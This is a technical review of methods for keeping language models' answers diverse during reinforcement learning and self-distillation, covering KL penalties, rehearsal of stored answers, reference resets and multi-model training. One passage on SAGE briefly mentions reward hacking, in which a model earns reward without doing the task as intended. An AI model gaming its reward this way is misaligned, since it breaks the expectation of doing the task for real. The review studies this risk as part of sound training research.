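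With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max raised average pass@8 by 36 points over a variant of GRPO (a 90% relative gain) and nearly doubled the effective number of modes. UCPO did much worse in this test. On graph colouring, UCPO left pass@8 almost unchanged, while Re:Max raised it by 62 points. UCPO can only reweight correct answers in the current batch, and a model this small may often produce none.

Replaying modes with equal weight contributed to the gain. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead replayed modes in proportion to how often the model had found them, the model produced about 0.6 fewer modes per graph-colouring problem, and its pass@8 was 6.6 points lower.

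On harder graph-colouring problems, replay raised the effective number of modes only from 1.04 to 1.55 with one training method and from 1.13 to 1.48 with another. The training experiments cover models of up to 3 billion parameters. Replay can preserve only the modes that a model finds, and it needs a checker that can tell solutions apart. Such a checker is much harder to build for a written proof or an essay than for a coloured graph.

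## KL penalties that hold a model near its starting point

To apply a KL penalty, developers keep a copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the copy's. The penalty doesn't require a checker that can tell solutions apart. If the reference model solves a problem in several ways, a model that stays close to it should keep them. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in practice, and the formula for the model that maximizes the penalized reward explains much of the disagreement.

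### The ideal penalized model

Let π(y) be the trained model's probability of writing answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training maximizes

J = Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is reverse KL, with the trained model first. Writing out the KL divergence with natural logarithms and collecting terms gives

J = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β))].

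Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns those products into a probability distribution, π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

J = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on the trained model, and KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible model is therefore π*, the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. DPO's loss follows from the same formula.

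Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and gets the rest wrong. Correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones receive 0.

| Model | A | B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0.007% |

If the starting model is three times as likely to use correct method A as correct method B, that ratio stays the same at every strength of the KL penalty. The penalty can preserve the balance between correct methods, but it cannot make a rare method more common relative to the others.

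Unequal rewards change this. If B earns only 0.9, perhaps because of a small formatting deduction, the ratio of A to B becomes 3 × e^(0.1/β). This is 3.3 at β = 1, 8.2 at β = 0.1 and about 66,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a common setting, it is about 8 × 10⁴³, so B would not appear in any realistic number of samples.

### Two readings of the formula

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, argue that the penalty preserves diversity if the starting model is reasonably capable. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 nodes, first on ten random routes for each training pair of start and destination, then with reinforcement learning. They measured diversity by counting the different correct routes in 100 attempts.

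Without a penalty, accuracy on the training pairs reached 100%, but diversity kept falling until the model produced one route per pair. Accuracy on new pairs then fell too. With a penalty, the model kept many routes but made more mistakes on the training pairs. A stronger penalty increased both effects.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for the settings developers usually choose. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which was more likely at the start.

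The formula does not fully explain this result. With equal rewards, the ideal model keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so no run should have settled on 2. This probably happened because a weak penalty barely penalizes a model for dropping an answer. In the example above, a model that always uses A loses only 0.0003 of reward at β = 0.001, and chance differences between samples can easily outweigh that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to drop answers to the goal of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

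The two positions are based on different starting models and penalties. Wang and colleagues' model had learned from random routes, so its reference distribution was already varied, and their penalty was strong enough to reduce accuracy. GX-Chen and colleagues study weak penalties and references that strongly favour one answer. If the reference produces answer A a thousand times as often as answer B, preserving that ratio does little for diversity.

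Definitions of collapse also differ. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that every answer the reference model can produce keeps a nonzero probability, and counts this as avoiding collapse. That definition would still be met if an answer's probability fell to 10⁻⁴⁴. GX-Chen and colleagues require all high-reward answers to have high probability, which is much closer to what a self-training loop needs.

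Even in Wang and colleagues' theory, training can settle at a point where a valid next step has zero probability, so a KL penalty is better at preserving a method than at restoring one the model has lost.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, MARA, changes the rewards. In each batch, it finds the good answer z that is likeliest under the reference model, then gives every good answer y a reward of

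R(z) + β ln[π₀(z)/π₀(y)].

In the example with β = 0.1, B's reward would be 1.11 instead of 1. This offsets its lower starting share, so the optimal policy produces A and B equally often. In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

The benefit was less clear on open-ended chat questions with Qwen3-1.7B. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.0 before training and 3.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It was 4.1 with MARA using reverse KL and 4.6 with MARA using forward KL, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. MARA uses the probability of the whole text, so, like UCPO, it can reward unusual wording as well as a rare method.

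### Reversing the direction of the penalty

Forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), detects lost answers better than reverse KL because it averages over the reference model's answers, including those the trained model has stopped writing, while reverse KL averages only over the trained model's answers.

With a forward-KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the ideal model is

π(y) = βπ₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is the constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Correct answers with equal rewards still keep their original ratio, so forward KL does not make a rare method more common either. But a lower reward reduces an answer's share far less. When B earns 0.9 and β is 0.001, B keeps about 0.1% of the probability, compared with roughly 10⁻⁴⁴ under reverse KL.

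GX-Chen and colleagues would still call this collapse, since A has 99.8% of the probability. But the difference matters for self-training, because an answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 5% chance of appearing in 50 attempts, so a later round can still find it and train on it.

Forward KL also preserves mistakes. In the original example with β = 0.1, wrong answers keep 5.8% of the probability, compared with 0.007% under reverse KL. *SAGE* (Lee et al., 2026) objects to forward KL for this reason but warns that removing the penalty can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended.

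Experiments labelled "reverse KL" may not follow the reverse-KL formula exactly. GRPO usually estimates the penalty for each sampled answer as r − ln r − 1, where r = π₀/π. The average of this estimate is the reverse KL, but differentiating it answer by answer gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL. The samples still come from the trained model, though, so an answer it no longer writes doesn't affect the update.

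### How DPH-RL rehearses old answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, avoid that problem by storing answers from the starting model. Their method, DPH-RL, first has the model answer every training question eight times. Questions with at least six correct answers for Llama models, or seven for Qwen models, are candidates for a "near-perfect" set. The model then answers each candidate once more, and only those it answers correctly enter the set. All other questions form an exploration set.

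For the Llama model's database-query task, this put 2,248 questions in the near-perfect set and 6,710 in the exploration set. Training minimizes

L = L_explore + ηL_keep.

L_explore is the usual clipped reinforcement-learning loss, without a KL penalty, so the model can move freely on questions it often gets wrong. L_keep covers the near-perfect questions and has two versions:

- **Forward KL** uses −ln π(a) for each stored answer a, apart from a constant. This amounts to training the model to reproduce its old answers.
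- **Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence** uses ½u ln u − ½(u + 1) ln[(u + 1)/2], where u = π(a)/π₀(a). As a stored answer vanishes, this loss levels off at 0.35, so its pull on a nearly lost answer is much weaker than that of forward KL.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird database-query dataset and also tested it on Spider, another query dataset, and on mathematics. In the table, "greedy" is accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token, a form of pass@1. The maths column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

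| Training | Bird greedy | Bird pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 | Maths pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no KL | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

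On Bird, reverse KL preserved pass@16 almost as well as DPH-RL, but it did worse on other tasks. On Spider, forward KL lost 7.5 points of pass@16, while reverse KL lost 12.6, as much as GRPO without a penalty. In mathematics, the reverse-KL model did worse than the models with no penalty, while both DPH-RL models stayed close to their starting score.

The direction of the KL divergence does not explain all of this, because the reverse-KL baseline also lacked stored answers. Li and colleagues tested divergences between forward and reverse KL, using a parameter α that moves the divergence towards forward KL as it rises. At α = 0.2, the setting closest to reverse KL, the maths average was already 57.9. Spider pass@16 was 80.1 at that setting and 83.6 at α = 0.8. Rehearsal may therefore explain most of the recovery in mathematics, while the direction of the divergence seems more important on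 Spider.

Results after training on mathematics were similar. For Llama, average pass@k on seven benchmarks fell from 55.1 to 49.6 with reverse KL and to 51.8 with GRPO, but only to 54.4 with forward KL and 54.2 with JS. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL and to 70.7 with JS.

The amount of rehearsal controls a trade-off between accuracy and diversity. Rehearsing every question while also using every question for exploration raised Bird pass@16 to 76.6, above the starting model's 75.0, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4, lower than with GRPO. Li and colleagues recommend rehearsing only the questions that the starting model solves in all eight attempts. Rehearsing just these 692 questions gave a pass@16 of 73.5 on Bird and 87.2 on Spider, with a greedy accuracy of 61.4 on Bird.

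That version also keeps all eight answers to each question instead of one. If 10% of the correct answers use a particular method, eight stored answers have a 57% chance of including it, compared with 10% for a single answer. But the stored answers cover only easy questions, so they don't directly protect rare approaches to hard problems.

DPH-RL adds little computation during training because it doesn't need to run a reference model alongside the model being trained. The initial sampling requires 71,664 generations, eight for each of 8,958 questions, and later rounds could reuse them.

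### The accuracy cost of a strong penalty

A developer could instead make an ordinary KL penalty stronger. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with GRPO and compared KL coefficients (β) of 0.001 and 0.04. The stronger penalty delayed the collapse in accuracy but left the model substantially less accurate. They present this comparison only as a graph, which does not show whether solutions stayed more varied. In Li and colleagues' tests on Bird, reverse-KL coefficients above 0.02 left the model no better than DAPO, so they used 0.01.

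The formula for the ideal model does not predict this drawback. In the three-answer example, the optimal model at β = 0.04 is almost always correct. But the formula assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately, whereas an update to a neural network changes the probabilities of many tokens at once. If the KL divergence averages 0.05 per token over a 1,000-token answer, the total is 50. At β = 0.04, the penalty is 2, twice the reward for a correct answer.

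Early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusted β during training. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book explains that the developers chose a target KL divergence, then raised β when the model moved too far from the reference and lowered it when the model stayed too close. This makes runs easier to compare, but two models at the same distance from the reference can lose very different amounts of variety.

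In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly reverse KL tracks such losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on the 2024 AIME peaked, then continued training from that checkpoint with several penalty strengths (β), using the checkpoint as the reference. Performance improved briefly and then declined with β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, while it stayed stable but stopped improving with β at 1.

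After 100 further steps, stronger penalties had greatly reduced reverse KL, but forward KL had fallen much more slowly. We would expect this asymmetry if the model had dropped some of the reference model's answers, so a low reverse KL is weak evidence that a model has kept its range of answers. Huang and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a second estimator, whose gradient matches reverse KL, so the choice of estimator does not seem to explain the asymmetry.

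ARMOR replaces the KL penalty with examples. Each group of attempts includes one correct answer from the reference model, and training optimizes a mixture of the current model and the reference. After another 200 training steps, average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 45.8% and pass@16 from 60.5% to 62.3%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, another 220 steps raised accuracy from 45.6% to 54.3% and pass@16 from 70.6% to 72.2%.

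Pass@16 did not fall as accuracy rose, although extra attempts helped less than before. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the gap between average accuracy and pass@16 shrank from 25 points to 18. Huang and colleagues did not count distinct solution methods, so they could have missed some narrowing. Generating correct reference answers also takes extra computation, because the method discards failed attempts.

In ablations, using reference answers without the mixed objective kept training stable but produced smaller gains. Using the mixed objective without reference answers improved accuracy at first, but performance eventually collapsed. The reference answers therefore seem to provide most of the protection against collapse.

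### Fixed references and resets

With a fixed reference, the KL penalty pulls every later model toward the same starting point. This protects early variety but can limit useful changes. *Scaling Up RL* describes this problem in NVIDIA's long training run, which used β = 0.0001. As the model moved away from its reference, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates became smaller.

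The NVIDIA team therefore used hard resets, which replaced the reference with a recent copy of the trained model and cleared the optimizer's stored information about past updates. Training consisted of eight consecutive runs, with resets when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. Extending the first run without a reset caused scores on programming problems to drop sharply, while a reset allowed them to recover and keep rising. Since each reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

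The small penalty also slowed the loss of entropy compared with GRPO without a penalty, probably by slowing the model's movement, because the optimal model at β = 0.0001 would be extremely concentrated. NVIDIA's programming rewards depend on the share of tests passed, so the rewards for two solutions can easily differ by 0.1. In the optimal model, that difference would multiply the odds in favour of the better solution by e^1000.

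Resets let the changes from each stage add up. If a model reaches the optimum before every reset, its distribution after k stages is proportional to

π₀(y) e^(kR(y)/β).

Training to the optimum in each of k stages, with the reference reset to the current model before each stage, gives the same result as a single stage with a penalty 1/k as strong. Suppose output A has a reward of 1, output B has a reward of 0.9, the penalty strength β is 0.1, and the original probability ratio of A to B is 3 to 1. With a fixed reference, the ratio stops at 8.2 however long training continues. With a new reference for each of eight stages, it reaches about 8,900.

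Equal rewards would leave the ratio unchanged at the optimum, but finite training can still favour A by chance or through GRPO's tendency to amplify common answers. After a reset, the penalty holds the model near the new ratio instead of pulling it back towards the original ratio. If B has disappeared, the new reference no longer contains it.

The KL divergence within each stage can therefore be small even when the total change is large. When small shifts all go in the same direction, the divergence from the original model grows roughly with the square of the number of stages, so eight stages produce about 64 times the divergence of one. A developer who measures each model only against its latest reference would miss most of this change. An iterated DPO loop that uses the previous round's model as its reference has the same weakness.

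Keeping the original model as the reference is not always practical. When Huang and colleagues penalized distance from the base model instead of their best checkpoint, performance deteriorated rapidly. In ARMOR, resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps also gave higher accuracy than never resetting it. A loop could reset its reference while continuing to rehearse stored answers from the first model, which would keep some of the original solutions in training. Neither DPH-RL nor ARMOR tests this combination.

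## Self-distillation and its corrections

On-policy self-distillation also compares a model with a copy of itself, but the aim is to improve the model rather than limit how much it changes. The model being trained is the student, and the copy, which usually has a correct solution in its prompt, is the teacher. "On-policy" means that the student learns from answers it wrote itself.

### How the teacher scores an answer

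Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the method for mathematics and describe its steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a problem.
2. The teacher receives the problem, a correct solution and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but calculates its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer.
3. A divergence, such as forward or reverse KL, measures the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at each position.
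4. Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink the average gap.

Training with forward KL adjusts a token's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. If the student gives a token 20% and the teacher gives it 70%, training raises the student's probability. Each token therefore gets its own correction, whereas reinforcement learning on checked answers gives one reward for the whole text.

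An early version, OPSD, needs only one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO samples eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD's steps were still slower in one comparison at equal budget on an 8-billion-parameter model, taking 20.6 seconds each, against 11.2 for GRPO.

Robert and Qader call the loss of reasoning paths the field's main failure. The correct solution makes the teacher more certain, and because the teacher is derived from the student, a loss of variety in either can pass to the other.

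### Why familiar solutions gain most

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version of self-distillation in which the student writes several answers to a question and a checker marks them. For each answer, the teacher's prompt then contains one of the student's own correct answers, chosen at random and called the demonstration.

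For a fixed teacher and a KL penalty of strength β, they derive the ideal student:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp[S(y)/(1 + β)],

where S(y) is the average of ln[π₀(y | d)/π₀(y)] over demonstrations d. The score S(y) measures how much a typical demonstration raises the probability of answer y. In the formula for KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of S(y), and correct answers can all earn the same reward. Here, two correct answers can have different values of S(y), which changes their ratio.

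The common method usually scores higher because most demonstrations use it, and a model with a solution in its prompt tends to assign higher probability to similar solutions. A correct but unusual answer is more often scored against a demonstration that takes a different approach, so it tends to score lower.

Suppose the model uses method A three times as often as method B, and each demonstration doubles the odds of its own method over the other. One round of training raises the odds of A from 3 to 4.2 without a penalty, or to 3.6 with β = 1. If each trained student became the starting model for another round without a penalty, the odds would rise to 6.5 and then 10.8, because A would supply a growing share of the demonstrations.

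The formula does not guarantee narrowing, because B would gain if demonstrations supported B more than A on average. The formula also assumes a fixed teacher, whereas the teacher in the experiments was a moving average of the student's recent weights.

### Two good regions, one survivor

Nicolicioiu and colleagues first tested the idea on a list of 100 actions divided into quarters. Actions in the first and third quarters earned a reward, and the starting model slightly favoured one of these two quarters. The simulated teacher raised the probability of actions close to a correct sample from the student.

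GRPO kept both rewarded regions whenever it had a KL penalty, but self-distillation ended up in the favoured region at every penalty strength. According to the formula, a strong penalty should at least weaken this collapse, but the simulated teacher changes with the student and gives distant actions almost no probability. A real model given one proof probably wouldn't give all other proofs so little probability, so the example is a better guide to how the collapse can happen than to how severe it will be.

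### Finding paths through a graph

The next experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to find a path from a start node to a named target. Four chains of nodes led away from the start, and the nodes in each chain had names from one category, such as birds or fruits. Two chains ended at the target, one often shorter than the other. Semantic diversity was the number of categories across 64 attempts, so rewording an answer could not raise it.

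After 1,000 training steps, self-distillation had good pass@1 on familiar graphs and the best pass@1 on larger ones. Its pass@k barely rose with more attempts, and its semantic diversity was lower than GRPO's. GRPO's diversity was also fairly low, but it rose considerably when the researchers added a reward for each attempt that used different categories from the others.

A harder test removed an edge from the routes to one of the targets, so a model that had learned only the easy routes would fail. The self-distilled model solved none of the problems in this test. The paper presents these results as graphs, based on three runs per method.

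Nicolicioiu and colleagues used correct paths from models trained with the diversity reward to make several increasingly varied sets of demonstrations, but students trained on any of these sets still had low semantic diversity. In the two-method example, an even mix of demonstrations would leave the odds unchanged, so unequal sampling cannot be the whole cause. The teacher's own preferences may also matter, as may scoring one token at a time, since an unusual first step can look wrong before the rest of the path is visible.

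### Science questions

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained two larger models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table shows results averaged across the four subjects and three runs. In the version with three demonstrations, three separate teachers score each answer.

| Training | Qwen3-8B pass@1 | Qwen3-8B pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B pass@1 | Olmo-3-7B pass@16 |
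|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 75.3 |

Fifteen extra attempts raised Olmo's score by 22 points after GRPO training but by only about 6 after self-distillation. Using three demonstrations in self-distillation took 5.8% more time per step and did not restore the larger gain. One exception was materials science, where the self-distilled Olmo beat the GRPO-trained version on both measures.

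Pass@16 is a doubtful measure of useful variety here, because random guessing among four options would score 99%. The table also omits the untrained models, so it does not show how much of the original variety either method lost. The graph task is stronger evidence because it directly measures the number of different routes.

Token entropy did not reliably track the loss of diversity. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models, despite their lower pass@16. On the graph task, they had lower entropy, but entropy did not distinguish ordinary GRPO from GRPO with the diversity reward.

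Each of these experiments was one continuous run. They are relevant to repeated distillation because the moving teacher can inherit the student's loss of diversity. But none of them used a fully trained student as the teacher for a new run, so the results don't show how much diversity is lost per round.

### Keeping losses out of the next teacher

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, come closest to measuring how losses compound. They distilled Olmo 3 7B on the chemistry questions and varied the divergence and how quickly the teacher followed the student. Entropy collapsed with reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the current student. A teacher that took only 5% of its weights from the student at each update behaved much like a frozen one, and combining it with a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL prevented the collapse.

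Part of the explanation is an identity that holds on average for a student trained to a local optimum with forward KL on fixed data:

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL.

A student that cannot match its teacher exactly therefore has higher entropy than the teacher, which can offset the drop in entropy that the demonstration causes in the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman also distilled larger Qwen3 models into a smaller one and found that the direction of the KL divergence affected entropy two to three times as much as whether the student or the teacher generated the training text.

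Each setting had one continuous run with one seed, and entropy was the only measure of variety. Relying on entropy is a serious limit, because Nicolicioiu and colleagues saw low pass@16 in science experiments based on the published configuration that Zucchet and Linderman found to keep entropy stable. A slow teacher and a mixed divergence may therefore prevent outright collapse without keeping all the useful alternatives.

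### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) keep the usual reverse-KL loss at every token and add a forward-KL correction where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. The correction applies at 15% to 20% of positions. To save memory, they compute it over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

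The teacher was a separate, larger model, Qwen3-8B. In its answers to competition problems, 18.5% of tokens had an entropy of at least 1. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained by ordinary distillation with reverse KL had 6.8% such tokens. The added term brought the student's distribution much closer to the teacher's.

Across six maths benchmarks, it raised average pass@8 by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. When the 1.7-billion-parameter student was trained with an entropy bonus, its entropy stayed at a similar level, but it scored lower on most measures and matched the teacher less closely at uncertain tokens.

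Adding forward KL only at uncertain tokens seems to help accuracy more than diversity. In one comparison on four benchmarks, this selective version averaged 31.7% accuracy and 50.7% pass@8, while adding forward KL at every token averaged 30.2% and 51.1%.

This experiment used a single stage of training with a fixed teacher, so it provides little direct evidence about repeated self-distillation. If the teacher were a copy of the student, its entropy would fall as the student's outputs became less diverse. Fewer tokens would then pass the 0.8 threshold, and the correction would weaken just when it was needed.

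### Shrinking updates that bring little correction

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, used a teacher closer to the student: a version of the same Qwen3 model that had already trained with GRPO. Their method needs the teacher's probability only for the token the student chose. If p is the student's probability for that token and q the teacher's, the update has strength

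A = ln q − ln p.

To a first approximation, the change in entropy is proportional to A × D, where D depends only on the student's probabilities. As in reinforcement learning, raising the probability of tokens that are already likely tends to lower entropy.

Most of the entropy loss came from tokens on which the two models almost agreed. Each such update had a tiny effect, but there were a great many of them. The method therefore leaves entropy-raising updates alone and multiplies each entropy-lowering one by

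w = |q − p|/(q + p).

If the student gives a likely token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 55%, only 5% of the update remains. If the student gives a bad token 2% and the teacher gives it 0.01%, 99% of the update remains, so the method still corrects clear mistakes.

The table averages results on four sets of competition problems.

| Model | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@16 | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@16 |
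|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 47.6 | 67.5 | 42.2 | 67.5 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 46.4 | 65.0 | 41.0 | 63.6 |
| Student, entropy-aware distillation | 47.7 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 65.9 |
| Student, influence-directed distillation | 47.8 | 70.0 | 42.2 | 68.4 |

Influence-directed distillation improves average pass@16 by about five points over ordinary distillation without lowering average pass@1. However, seven of its eight pass@16 scores are exact multiples of 1/30. A single batch of 16 attempts per problem would produce such scores on a set of 30 problems, but the estimator the paper describes, which uses 128 attempts, would be very unlikely to. The scores may therefore be noisier than those of the other methods.

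The teacher stayed fixed here too, and training ran once. The rule could transfer to a repeated loop more easily than an entropy threshold could, since it doesn't require an uncertain teacher. But it cannot restore a solution method that the student no longer samples.

### Reheating a model that has narrowed

A teacher can also differ from the student only in temperature. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang and colleagues trained collapsed models to match their own probabilities at a temperature of 1.2 before returning to reinforcement learning. This distillation raised token entropy from below 0.08 to above 0.12 in just 6 steps for the 4-billion-parameter model and 15 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

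Entropy rose slowly at first and then jumped. Around the jump, sampled answers diverged from the model's most likely answer after about 49 tokens instead of 57. Yang and colleagues suggest that some alternative steps had become likely enough to appear in the student's text, and that these steps led the student into further unfamiliar text. Accuracy stayed stable on a maths test and a general science test.

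If one token has a probability of 99.9% and another has 0.1%, reheating raises the second to only about 0.3% in the teacher's probabilities. Reheating can therefore make a neglected method easier to sample, but it helps little if the method has almost disappeared.

Here, even reverse KL raises entropy, because the teacher is always flatter than the student. But restoring entropy was not enough by itself. After further reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model reheated with reverse KL had a pass@8 of 50.1%, 4.6 points lower than with forward KL and 1.5 points lower than with ordinary continued training.

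The experiments include many small distillation steps but only one cycle of collapse, reheating and further reinforcement learning. An obvious next test is to repeat that cycle whenever entropy falls. Timing would matter, because the same treatment made entropy grow out of control within a few steps in models that had not collapsed.

### Simple sampling and fine-tuning

Other loops have no informed teacher. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, using a chosen temperature and truncation, then fine-tuned the original model once on the unchecked solutions.

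*A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced SePT, a repeated version of self-distillation for mathematics. The model answers a batch of 128 questions at a low temperature, trains on its unchecked answers, and then answers the next batch with its new weights. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Method | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple self-distillation | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 (k = 5) |
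| Simple self-distillation | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 (k = 5) |
| Simple self-distillation | GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 (k = 5) |
| SePT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 → 39.5 | 61.0 → 67.9 (k = 32) |
| SePT | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 → 32.3 | 62.2 → 65.3 (k = 32) |
| SePT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.5 → 20.0 | 55.3 → 53.4 (k = 32) |

Four extra attempts raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score by 11 points before simple self-distillation and by 16 points after it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the method's effects at two kinds of position in a program. Where only one token is right, truncation removes improbable errors. Where several tokens could begin a reasonable solution, a high temperature makes their probabilities more even. Tuning the original model's sampler could not match the result, because a single setting has to serve both kinds of position.

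The explanation does not depend on the training solutions being good. When Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation, about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on these outputs still raised the larger model's pass@1 to 48.1% and pass@5 to 64.0%.

These results come from a single round, and the same settings could do harm if repeated. One of the better combinations in their search trained on text sampled at a temperature of 2 from the ten most likely tokens. Suppose the right token starts at 99% and nine wrong ones share most of the rest. If each new model fitted the sampled text perfectly, the right token would fall to about 77% after one round and 21% after three. Repeated training would need a lower temperature or stricter truncation, though the effects of strict truncation also compound over rounds.

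SePT has the opposite risk, because its low sampling temperature sharpens the model again in each round. At T = 0.6, five rounds in which the model fit its samples perfectly would turn a 60/40 split into 99.5/0.5. SePT limits this sharpening by taking small training steps and raising the temperature to 1 over the first two of its three passes through the questions. At a temperature of 1, training on the model's own text doesn't push it in any consistent direction.

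Refreshing the training text was important for accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 39.5% pass@1 with SePT but only 21.0% when trained on a fixed set of low-temperature answers, although the fixed set still gave a pass@32 of 65.2%. SePT is direct evidence that a model can distil itself repeatedly without losing pass@k. But going from 1 attempt to 32 added 38 points before SePT and 28 after it, so the answers became less complementary even as more problems became solvable. The comparison may also overstate SePT's benefit, because Li and colleagues chose one sampling temperature for the untrained model by its average score, and their tests show that pass@32 benefits from a higher temperature than pass@1 does.

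## Training several models instead of one

When a self-training loop has only one model, a solution method the model stops using is lost unless human text or a stored example brings it back. If developers train several models side by side, another model may still use the method and can supply examples of it.

Developers can train several models in three main ways. They can train each model on different data, so that the models behave differently. They can train the models on each other's outputs. They can also use population-based training, which repeatedly overwrites weak models with copies of strong ones and so makes the models more alike. The first two methods can help keep the group varied, and experiments often combine them.

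### Variety within and between models

A group of models can produce diverse outputs even if no single member does. Suppose three models each always solve a problem by a different method. Two answers drawn at random from their pooled outputs use different methods two-thirds of the time, just as they would if one model used all three methods equally often. But sampling a single member always gives the same method, and if the developers later keep only that member, they lose the other two methods.

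Training extra models protects best against narrowing that happens by chance. Suppose self-training eventually leaves each model with only one of two equally good methods, with a 50% chance of either. Three separately trained models all end up with the same method 25% of the time, and eight do so less than 1% of the time.

Training several models protects much less against a pressure that pushes every model in the same direction. If the checker or a low temperature favours one method, every copy of the model will drift towards it. The models then need some source of difference, such as different training data or starting models.

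### Three generators and three critics

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, started with six copies of one model, three as generators and three as critics. Each round had four steps:

1. Each generator answers every question.
2. Each critic reads a summary of the other models' answers and writes a revised answer.
3. The most common revised answer counts as correct, so the loop needs no answer key.
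4. Each generator trains on its own original answers that match the majority. Each critic trains on its own debates that ended with the majority answer, including some that began with a wrong one.

Each model receives the others' answers during the debate, but its training set comes from its own part in the debate. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions from the three easiest levels of MATH after training on 500 other questions.

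| Method | Phi-3 (4B) | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| Debate between untrained copies | 53.4 | 18.2 |
| Debate between copies of one trained model, one round | 56.8 | 19.2 |
| Multiagent Finetuning, one round | 58.8 | 22.5 |
| Multiagent Finetuning, five rounds | 66.0 | 28.2 |

Accuracy with a single trained model levelled off after one round and then fell, while the group kept improving. By round five, the group was at least nine points ahead with both Phi-3 and Mistral. The standard errors are about two points, so this gap is unlikely to be noise, but Phi-3's two-point gap after one round could be.

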